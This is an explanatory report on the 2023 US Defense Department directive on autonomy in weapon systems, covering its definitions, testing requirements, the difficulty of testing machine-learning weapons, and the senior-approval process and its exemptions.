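# Testing and Approval Requirements in the 2023 US Directive on Autonomous Weapons (DoD Directive 3000.09)

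## What the directive governs and the terms it uses

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. It applies to how the armed services design, test, buy and use such weapons. It allows them under certain conditions, chiefly realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out to correct some news reports that the directive bans these weapons. Below, "the Pentagon" means the department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and "the directive" without a year means the version of 25 January 2023.

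### A department rule, not a law

A Pentagon directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it, according to the Department of War's rulebook for such documents, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). It binds the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Weapons makers build to 3000.09 only because their customer must follow it. The directive does not bind them, because the Pentagon has to put its direction to the public in the Code of Federal Regulations.

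The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, which has asked only to be notified. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to tell the defense committees about any change and the reasons for it. Under the department's internal rules, the office in charge of a directive reviews it every year, partly to check that it matches the current administration's policies, and should update or cancel it within ten years. The rules now limit ordinary directives to 12 pages and bar them from including procedures. The 2023 version of 3000.09 is 24 pages long, and much of it is detailed guidelines for testing and review, so a rewrite that kept to the limit would probably have to drop that detail or move it to another document.

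Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. That summer, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively, according to a notice the Federation of American Scientists published the week after the signing. The 2012 directive would have lapsed in November 2022 unless officials reissued it or certified it as current, but a 2017 amendment removed the expiry date and updated titles and references. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the full reissue of January 2023. In the department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials cited a decade of change in the department and the world, along with the department's own timetable for reissuing directives.

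The 2023 directive keeps much of the 2012 text, but it has requirements for artificial intelligence in nearly every section, while the 2012 version does not mention AI. In 2012 the Pentagon promised that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons work as expected. In 2023 it promised "sufficient confidence" that they do, which is weaker and probably more honest. The White House ordered a further update in its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

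### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon classifies weapons by which decisions are left to the operator. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 wording was "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

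The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and destroys them. The person launching it chooses an area and a kind of target, but not the particular radar. The Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The directive's glossary supports that reading, because choosing a general class of target does not count as selecting a target.

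An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, but its operators can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that protects US warships from incoming missiles, is an example. The U.S. Navy describes it as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The Navy does not use the directive's label in that description, but Phalanx fits it because nobody aboard picks out the missile and the crew can hold fire. The usefulness of that control depends on the time available, and the crew has only seconds to act when a missile is close to the ship.

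A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in by itself. The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. According to Just Security, early versions could keep chasing a target after losing the data link, but an operator had already chosen that target.

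The boundary around this last category is less sharp than it looks, because the definition depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do, not on what it could do. Anduril, another American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter arrangement in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. So a drone that could plausibly run as an autonomous weapon reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by operating procedure. "Fire and forget" homing missiles raise a similar difficulty. Some lock on only after launch, but the Pentagon counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the probability that the seeker will find only the chosen target in its field of view. Those tactics don't guarantee that the missile will engage the target the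 operator selected.

The definition is also unclear about groups of targets. Under the 2023 glossary, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, and the answer determines whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous.

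None of these categories depends on how the weapon recognizes a target. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, a signal that engineers can describe in advance. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence identified in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive and pick its targets. Both would count as autonomous weapons under the directive, though it is likely to be much harder to foresee what the V2U will attack.

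### What the directive leaves out

The scope is wide in some directions. It takes in lethal and non-lethal force, crewed and uncrewed platforms, and semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. But the Pentagon excluded a number of things:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles
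- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons

The last item is new in the 2023 version and may turn out to be the largest. Software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets to a commander does not fire weapons, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it, even when its mistakes determine what a weapon hits. Just Security considers the status of such planning software unclear and cites the war in Iran, where AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

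### Four testing terms and one example

The Pentagon requires verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing for every weapon the directive covers, but the directive's glossary defines none of these terms. To tell them apart, suppose the Army wants an automatic gun to protect a base from small drones. The written specification requires the gun to detect a drone at one kilometer, fire within four seconds, and never fire with its barrel less than ten degrees above the horizon, so that it cannot hit people on the ground.

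Verification checks the gun against that document. Engineers measure the detection range, time the shots, and lower the barrel to nine degrees to confirm that the gun doesn't fire. Validation checks whether a gun that meets the specification does what the soldiers at the base need. For example, a gun at a coastal base might fire at seagulls. If the specification doesn't mention seagulls, the gun would pass verification but fail validation.

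The other two terms, developmental and operational testing, differ in who does the testing and under what conditions. In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the Army's program office test the gun while they are still building it, often at a range, with one target drone at a time and engineers on hand to fix what breaks. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the gun under realistic conditions before full fielding and again after major changes. They might use it in rain and darkness while an opposing team flies decoys and a friendly helicopter comes in to land. Verification and validation can take place during both.

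The directive exists to prevent cases like that helicopter. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive calls for weapons that "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". The definition expressly excludes reading "minimize" as the lowest possible risk, which a gun could achieve by never firing.

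### Programmed and learned behavior

The gun needs a way to tell a drone from a gull. In a programmed system, engineers write the rule. For example, the gun might treat an object as a drone if it is under a meter wide, flies at a steady speed and gives off a radio signal. The rule may be a poor one, but a tester can read it, see where it is likely to fail, such as with a drone that flies without a radio link, and test those cases.

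In a learned system, a statistical model replaces the written rule. Engineers collect many thousands of pictures, label each one "drone" or "not drone", and run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to tell what the gun will do with a picture it has never processed before.

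The difficulty comes from training, which pushes the model toward right answers on the pictures in the collection and on others like them. Many different settings of the model's numbers fit the collection about equally well but give different answers on other kinds of pictures, and training arrives at one of these settings without regard to how it handles fog, snow or a new make of drone. The model may also have learned a shortcut. If most of the drones in the collection flew against clear sky and most of the gulls over water, the model may be sorting partly by background and could mistake a drone flying low over the sea for a bird. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a *distribution shift*. In war, an enemy has good reason to create one on purpose, with paint, decoys or an odd flight path.

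Even a large number of tests gives limited assurance. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the gun never fires at the wrong thing. If the true chance of a wrong shot in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once *p* rises above about 1 percent. The testers can then be fairly confident that the error rate is under about 1 percent, but only for the same mix of conditions. If all 300 trials took place in clear weather, they don't establish an error rate for fog. The same arithmetic applies to programmed and learned guns, but engineers can use a programmed gun's written rules to reason about untested conditions, and they have much less to reason from with a learned gun.

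The gun also cannot be relied on to detect when a picture is unlike anything in its training. A learned model can return a high confidence score for such a picture, so a low score is an unreliable trigger for stopping and asking the operator. When engineers find a fault, they usually repair it by training the model again on new pictures, which can change answers that were right before. This is why the Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as its example of a change that would require a weapon to be tested again.

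Programmed weapons also surprise their makers when rules interact in unforeseen ways or a situation arises in battle that nobody imagined. The difference in predictability between them and weapons that use machine learning is one of degree, but it is large. The directive's glossary does not draw this distinction, since it defines neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning, and for "robust AI" it refers readers to a separate strategy document.

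### Control or responsibility

Testing and senior approval could make weapons with learned behavior more predictable by exposing dangerous behavior early enough to address it. Or they could mainly establish who is responsible for the decision to field such a weapon, leaving its behavior about as uncertain as before.

The most convincing evidence of real control would be a case in which testers tried a learned weapon in conditions its training had missed and found a fault, and officials then changed, restricted or rejected the weapon. Numerical thresholds that a weapon can fail would also count, as would field monitoring that had led to a retest. The evidence would favor responsibility over control if reviewers checked that plans and training materials existed but not how the weapon performed, if officials waived reviews or never asked for changes, or if a weapon with every required signature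 hit the wrong target and no test had covered the conditions that caused the error. A short list of refusals would prove little either way, because a service may quietly drop a weak proposal before anyone reviews it.

The two purposes can also work together. An official who has to sign off on a weapon has a reason to demand better tests, and this may be the most useful effect of requiring a signature. But those tests help the official only if they show how the weapon will behave in situations it has not yet encountered, and they may not do so for systems that use machine learning.

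## What the 2023 directive requires testing to show

Paragraph 1.2.a of the directive describes what the Pentagon wants to be confident of before troops use a weapon, and the one-page Section 3 describes the testing that should produce that confidence. Both apply to every weapon the directive covers, whether or not it needs approval from senior officials, so they cover the Switchblade and the Phalanx gun as well as drones that find and attack targets on their own.

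Section 3 also applies no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon, and whether or not the Secretary's staff oversees its testing. This clause is new, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. The clause matters because some of the department's many ways of buying weapons get much less oversight from senior officials than others.

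### What the Pentagon wants to be confident of

The first aim is for weapons to "function as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its behavior after seeing a weapon at work. If the base-defense gun from the previous section recognizes drones partly by their radio signal, the enemy will soon send drones that fly without one. A realistic test therefore needs an opposing team that is free to try such countermeasures.

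Testers still have to guess what a real opponent would do. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), no data exists on how adversaries would behave in a future war, and those adversaries work to hide and falsify what they can. It also warns that small, clever changes to the input can easily deceive machine-learning components. The word "practicable" lets testers leave out far-fetched tricks, which is reasonable on a limited budget, but someone has to judge in advance which tricks are far-fetched.

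The second aim is for a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get more input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That seems right, although the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could intend a weapon to operate across a very large area of ocean for several days.

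Engineers can enforce a time limit and a geographic boundary with a few lines of ordinary code that cut the weapon off regardless of a learned component's output. Testers can check the code by flying a target across the boundary. The clause's "other" constraints are much harder to satisfy. If the commander wants the gun to fire only in clear weather, for example, the gun has to detect fog. Learned models are unreliable at detecting that conditions have become unfamiliar, which is when their behavior is most likely to go wrong.

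The third aim is that weapons be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a manufacturer could not excuse a bad shot by saying that nobody had foreseen the situation. This makes the definition one of the directive's stronger passages for controlling behavior as well as paperwork.

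Paragraph 1.2.a also asks for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre connects this new language to deep learning, which trains large neural networks that often cannot be explained in this way. The Pentagon's testers seem to agree, since the Department of Defense's guidebook says that directly evaluating a machine-learning model's internal algorithm "can be impossible". The directive requires "appropriate" technologies, in proportion to the harm an unintended engagement could do. A program could probably satisfy this requirement by documenting the training data and the model's limits, without explaining individual decisions to fire.

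### What testers have to do before fielding

Section 3 begins by requiring rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". DOT&E, the operational testing office, defines emergent behavior in the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) as unexpected, unprogrammed behavior that arises when simple components interact. For example, two of the base-defense guns could each pass their tests alone but malfunction when placed side by side. The first gun might hit a drone, the second might mistake the falling pieces for new drones and fire at them, and the first might then react to the debris from that fire.

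Testers can't list such unanticipated behaviors beforehand, but they can look for them by running several systems together, simulating many random situations, and testing the weapon at the edges of the conditions it is meant for. But Section 3 requires only the analysis. A team that found the debris problem and wrote it up would have complied with this clause, and other people would decide whether to fix the guns.

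For weapons with AI, testers must also show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This test is limited because a gun can meet its written requirements and still not do what the base needs, as in the seagull example. The armed services have a separate duty to design weapons whose AI holds up in real-world settings and against attempts to fool it, but the testing clause only requires testers to check the AI against its design requirements.

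Good requirements for autonomous systems are hard to write. The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not touch objects, they contradict the requirement to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, they can't include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may delete the autonomous behavior as "untestable" and leave only a vague goal. AI that is robust according to any of these documents might still do something dangerous.

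DOT&E's manual goes much further. Developers keep data for training, tuning and checking the model, but operational testers hold an independent test set that the developers never see. That set must include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can find out how well the model performs when conditions change. The Pentagon's testing rules address distribution shift most directly here. However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the gun's model does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, such as the models behind chatbots, until procedures for testing them mature. Section 3 still covers weapons that use those methods, but their operational testers lack this detailed guidance.

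Testers must also confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". If an enemy repaints its drones, for example, the gun's model must be retrained quickly on new pictures. The directive doesn't define "rapidly". DOT&E's manual notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so quick retraining is safe only if someone tests the new model.

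### Operating states and the problem of neural networks

Section 3 also requires any changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing to go through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new operating state, which the glossary defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". DOT&E can order tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the state transition matrix, which characterizes the system's ability to move from one state to another, may require testing the whole system again.

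Suppose the programmed version of the gun has four states. In Standby it does nothing, in Search it scans the sky, in Track it follows one object, and in Fire it shoots. Its matrix could look like this:

| From | To Standby | To Search | To Track | To Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standby** | – | yes | no | no |
| **Search** | yes | – | yes | no |
| **Track** | yes | yes | – | yes |
| **Fire** | yes | no | yes | – |

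The software forbids four of the twelve possible moves, including firing at anything the gun is not already tracking. Testers can try to force each forbidden move and confirm that the software blocks it.

Now the engineers add a fifth state, Coast, in which the gun predicts the path of a drone that has flown behind a hangar. The number of possible moves rises from twelve to twenty, so testers have eight new ones to examine. They will especially want to know whether the gun can go from Coast to Fire, which would mean shooting at a drone it cannot see. In another update, the engineers let the gun go straight from Search to Fire so that it can hit faster drones. This adds no state, but it allows a move that was previously forbidden and removes an important safeguard, which is a good reason to test the whole gun again. Real weapons have far more states. Ten on-off settings are enough for 1,024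 states and more than a million possible moves, though software can still check a list of that size.

The method works much less well if a neural network tells the drones from the gulls. The gun still has its four states, but the network determines, picture by picture, whether an object is worth tracking. If engineers retrain the network on winter pictures, the gun may start tracking gulls that it used to ignore. Comparing the old and new matrices would not reveal this, because every cell stays the same.

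There are other ways to apply the terms to a network. Treating each possible input as a state is unworkable, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10^24,000 possible forms. Treating the network's internal numbers as the gun's status is more sensible, and it would make every retrained model a new operating state that needs its own round of tests. This reading is cautious, but it would slow rapid reprogramming.

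Testers could also treat the conditions of use, such as fog, snow or a new make of drone, as the operating states. The guidebook uses the term "state space" for the conditions a simulation covers, and it estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. Ten factors with eight settings each give more than a billion. Testers can't try them all, but they can group them and sample each group. This may be the most useful approach for a weapon that uses machine learning, but it doesn't fit the directive's glossary, in which an operating state describes the system rather than its surroundings.

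The directive's testing requirements cover retrained networks, since Section 3 applies to "any further changes" to a weapon and directs testers to look for "other relevant changes" besides new states. But it doesn't specify how to tell when a retrained network has changed enough to need a full retest. DOT&E has to judge that without help from the matrix. DOT&E's manual partly addresses this by requiring test planners to state when, how and how often a model is trained, and program managers to set the criteria for new operational tests after fielding.

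A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to test. The guidebook describes such systems as not yet widespread and warns that test results would be only a snapshot of their performance. It gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice. On an ordinary reading, the vehicle has changed even though no engineer submitted a modification for testing, but the directive does not address such cases.

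Section 3 ends by requiring the service that owns a weapon to provide for ways to notice when changes in the design or the operational environment call for more testing. The mention of the environment is the closest the directive comes to naming distribution shift, in which a weapon can become unsafe even though its software has not changed. Under the manual, testers should also enable timely detection of drift in the incoming data and support ways to return a weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode. Monitoring will work better for some weapons than for others. A gun on a base can record everything it fires at, while a loitering munition that loses its data link and then destroys itself may leave little to monitor.

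### The 2012 and 2023 texts side by side

The vocabulary of states and matrices comes from the 2012 directive, and the 2023 glossary repeats the earlier definitions of both terms word for word. Scharre dates the start of the deep learning revolution to 2012, so the original drafters probably had conventional software in mind.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | Testing will "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | Testing will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
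| The enemy | Adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Emergent behavior | Analysis of behavior that results from complex environments | Analysis, whatever the cause |
| AI | No mention | Tests of robustness and of rapid reprogramming |
| Cyberattack | No specific testing | Repeated cyber testing |
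| Changes to software | Regression tests | "Best-available" methods |
| New operating state | Testing every time | Testing as DOT&E directs |
| Changed surroundings | No mention | Monitoring, with more testing if needed |

Regression testing checks that a change has not broken anything that used to work. Scharre considers the freer choice of methods important because the technology moves so fast. His view is reasonable because the directive went more than ten years between full rewrites.

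The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required tests of each new operating state, while the 2023 version requires them "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). This might be a sensible way to avoid trivial tests, but it makes the rule depend on the attention of an office that the Pentagon has since cut back.

The 2023 directive also removed a 2012 rule about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms and did not replace it. The rule required that such a weapon, if it lost communications, not choose targets that no operator had selected. It was one of the most testable requirements in either version, because a tester could cut the link and watch what the weapon did. Under the 2023 directive, a drone meant to pick its own targets after losing its link would presumably have to meet the rules for autonomous weapons.

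### Who writes the standards

In 2012 the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics had the main responsibility for the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability. The Pentagon split that job in two in 2018. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive divides the responsibility among several offices and drops the word "enforcement".

The armed services design the weapons and carry out the tests. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for operational testing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test AI.

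The research under secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. The directive assigns nobody the same task for the AI elements in general. The research under secretary and the digital and AI officer work together on testable requirements for carrying out the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and its 2022 strategy for responsible AI. For the base-defense gun, the non-AI requirements would cover the barrel angle and the firing delay, and the requirements based on the principles and strategy would have to cover the network that distinguishes drones from gulls.

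"Reliable" and "governable" are the most useful of the five here. A reliable system has well-defined uses and is tested within them throughout its life. A governable one can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Neither principle sets a limit on how often the gun may mistake a gull for a drone. The research under secretary's testing office published the guidebook in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the directive took effect. According to the guidebook, the principles still had "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation" in autonomous systems.

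The offices have not kept strictly to this division. The directive assigns guidance on testing AI to the digital and AI officer, but the research under secretary's office has also published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). This overlap is probably helpful, since the office that oversees developmental testing has to consider AI. But guidebooks are less binding than manuals. According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, instructions and manuals set out what the Pentagon requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The slides list DOT&E's manual as released but show a matching document for developmental testing only as a future item. Developmental testers, who work with the AI before operational testers do, therefore mostly have advice rather than requirements.

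DOT&E evaluates only the weapons under its oversight, and it approves test plans for major programs and others it selects. For a cheap drone outside that group, the service that wants the drone also judges the tests. Section 3 still applies to that drone, but it's unclear what happens to the retests that depend on DOT&E's direction when DOT&E doesn't oversee the program.

### No number to pass or fail

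The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence" or "acceptable levels" of risk. It requires the research under secretary to oversee research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected this work to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be. DOT&E's manual, published almost two years later, names measures of performance but leaves the targets to each program's requirements. Some programs may have strict figures in documents that aren't public.

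There is a good case for this flexibility. Some errors that would be acceptable in a gun shooting at missiles far out at sea would be unacceptable in a munition flying over a city, so one figure for all weapons would be too lax for some and too strict for others. The technology is also immature. The research under secretary's testing office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that methods for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult. CNAS (2025) recommends revising measures during testing, because a model's technical scores may not reflect how well the weapon performs in operations.

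A high accuracy score can also mislead, as the measures in DOT&E's manual show. Suppose 1,000 objects fly past the gun, 10 of them drones and 990 of them gulls. If the gun never fires, it classifies the 990 gulls correctly and scores 99 percent for *accuracy*, the share of all its judgments that are correct. If it fires at all 10 drones and also at 10 gulls, it again classifies 990 objects correctly, so its accuracy is still 99 percent. Two other measures distinguish these guns. *Recall* is the share of real drones the gun identifies, which is zero for the first gun and 100 percent for the second. *Precision* is the share of the gun's "drone" judgments that are correct, which is 50 percent for the second gun. An official who required only 99 percent accuracy would have approved both guns, though neither is acceptable.

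The argument against not setting a figure is that no test result is then bad enough to count as a failure. Officials can decide after seeing the results that their confidence is sufficient, possibly while a commander is asking for the weapon. Congress and other outsiders have nothing to compare the results with. Refusing approval is also harder, because an official has only personal judgment to set against a service that has already spent the money.

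The directive allows each program to set its own limit on unintended engagements but doesn't require it. A rule requiring this would avoid the objections to a single number for all weapons. Before testing begins, each program could have to state the highest rate of unintended engagements it will accept, the conditions in which that rate must hold, and how sure testers need to be that it does. The limit could differ between a ship's gun and a drone used in a city, and officials could revise it openly if it turned out to measure the wrong thing.

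One case in the guidebook shows what such a rule could change. Commanders badly want an autonomous system for an upcoming operation. Testers haven't tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but sending it now could save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether using it would be ethical. An agreed figure wouldn't settle that either, but officials who went ahead would know they were making an exception and would have to give a reason.

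## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is built and fielded

The military service that wants a weapon usually tests it and decides whether the results are good enough. For certain autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive moves part of that decision outside the service. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. Pentagon officials described this review as "something more" than the testing and oversight every weapon goes through, in a press release ASDNews published as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

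### Who signs, and when

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, sign before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is the third signer before development. The third signer before fielding is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees how the Pentagon buys and maintains weapons. Under the 2012 directive, a single under secretary held both of those jobs and signed both times, along with the policy under secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

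All three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. But neither of the officials who oversee testing standards signs before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering signs only before development, and the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) does not sign at either stage.

DOT&E has a seat on the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the 2023 directive created to support the reviews. The other members come from the approving officials' staffs, the department's lawyers, its digital and AI office and the Joint Staff. Members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so contractors can't join. The group makes no decisions. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said its job was to "put the paper package together" for senior leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates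 guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A service can also ask the group whether its weapon needs a review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Scharre writes that before 2023 it wasn't clear where to take such questions.

The first approval is required before formal development. For major programs, that stage begins at "Milestone B", the decision that commits the program to full engineering. For smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported Horowitz as saying that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which the site says includes lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. Engineers could therefore build an early drone that picks its own targets and fly it on a test range before any of these officials knows about it. This timing is reasonable,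 because it is hard to plan good tests for a weapon that exists only as an idea. But by the first approval, the service may already have spent a lot of money on the design and staked its reputation on it.

The rule for fielding is stricter. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including a prototyping project, so a weapon that troops use in operations needs the second approval even if the service calls it an experiment.

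### Plans before development, results before fielding

Suppose the Air Force wants a loitering munition much like the Harpy. Its operator picks an area and a type of radar, such as the type that guides a certain anti-aircraft missile, and the munition attacks any radar of that type it finds there. When the Air Force asks for the first approval, no finished weapon exists to test, so officials can check only the design and plans. Before fielding, they can look at test results.

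| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its doctrine and its training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the intended limits, or stop, or get more operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
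| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests to "a sufficient standard" | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
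| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The 2012 lists had five items before development and six before fielding, and each list now has seven. The item on non-targets is new, and Scharre calls it an important addition because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Oddly, the fielding list has no matching item requiring evidence from tests. Reviewers could complete the list without such evidence, though they would probably want it, since Section 3 requires realistic testing and the lawyers would need to know how well the weapon distinguishes its targets.

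The wording on test results is also loose. Before fielding, officials must verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability. Taken literally, this requirement would be met even if the weapon failed a thorough test. No sensible official would read it that way, but stricter wording would have required the tests to show that the weapon met the "sufficient standard" in its plan.

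Both lists begin with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase at the center of US policy on these weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. For the radar hunter, that could mean a commander who chooses the area, the type of radar and the hour of the attack. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. The approving officials therefore have to decide what is appropriate for each weapon, and test results can inform that decision but not settle it.

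### The four exemptions

Some weapons skip the senior review and go through the ordinary process for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks that leave very little time, or that come in overwhelming numbers)
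- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack

The last three cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. None of the four exempts a weapon from the testing requirements in Section 3.

Two of these exemptions are wider than they were in 2012. A supervised weapon defending a base or ship no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects. Scharre points out that people beside a malfunctioning weapon can shut it down by hand, a safeguard that is now optional. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and its remote supervisor can't see what is happening. That is less certain, because the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, and a weapon that keeps firing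 without a link to its operator arguably isn't one.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies, armed with an automatic cannon for its own protection, wanders near enemy tanks. It could fight them without senior approval as long as it doesn't target people, although tanks usually have people inside. A strict reviewer might answer that a robot sent towards the enemy is attacking, but the directive doesn't define "defending".

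It is also unclear who decides that a weapon is exempt, as Human Rights Watch complained in its review of the 2023 directive. The services have to submit any weapon that needs approval, which suggests that they make the first judgment. The working group gives advice only when a service asks for it. The 2023 version does require the acquisition under secretary to make sure that Pentagon buying rules call for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, so a wrongly claimed exemption would at least be documented. Scharre compares this to a new box on a form.

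The exemptions depend on how people use a weapon, so the directive bars commanders in the field from using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption unless the senior officials specifically approve. For instance, a commander couldn't set an exempt base-defense gun to attack vehicles along a road without that approval.

### Three invented weapons in the flow chart

A one-page flow chart puts these rules in order. First, a weapon goes to ordinary procurement if an earlier approval already covers it or if it is only for semi-autonomous use. The next three questions cover the other exemptions. A weapon that fits none of the exemptions goes to senior review, and if the officials refuse approval, the service may not develop or field it.

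The radar-hunting weapon needs approval both before it is built and before it is fielded. It is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It is not semi-autonomous, because its operator chose a type of radar, which does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive's glossary. The exemptions for protecting people and uncrewed vehicles don't apply because it attacks rather than defends, and the exemption for non-lethal force doesn't apply because it explodes.

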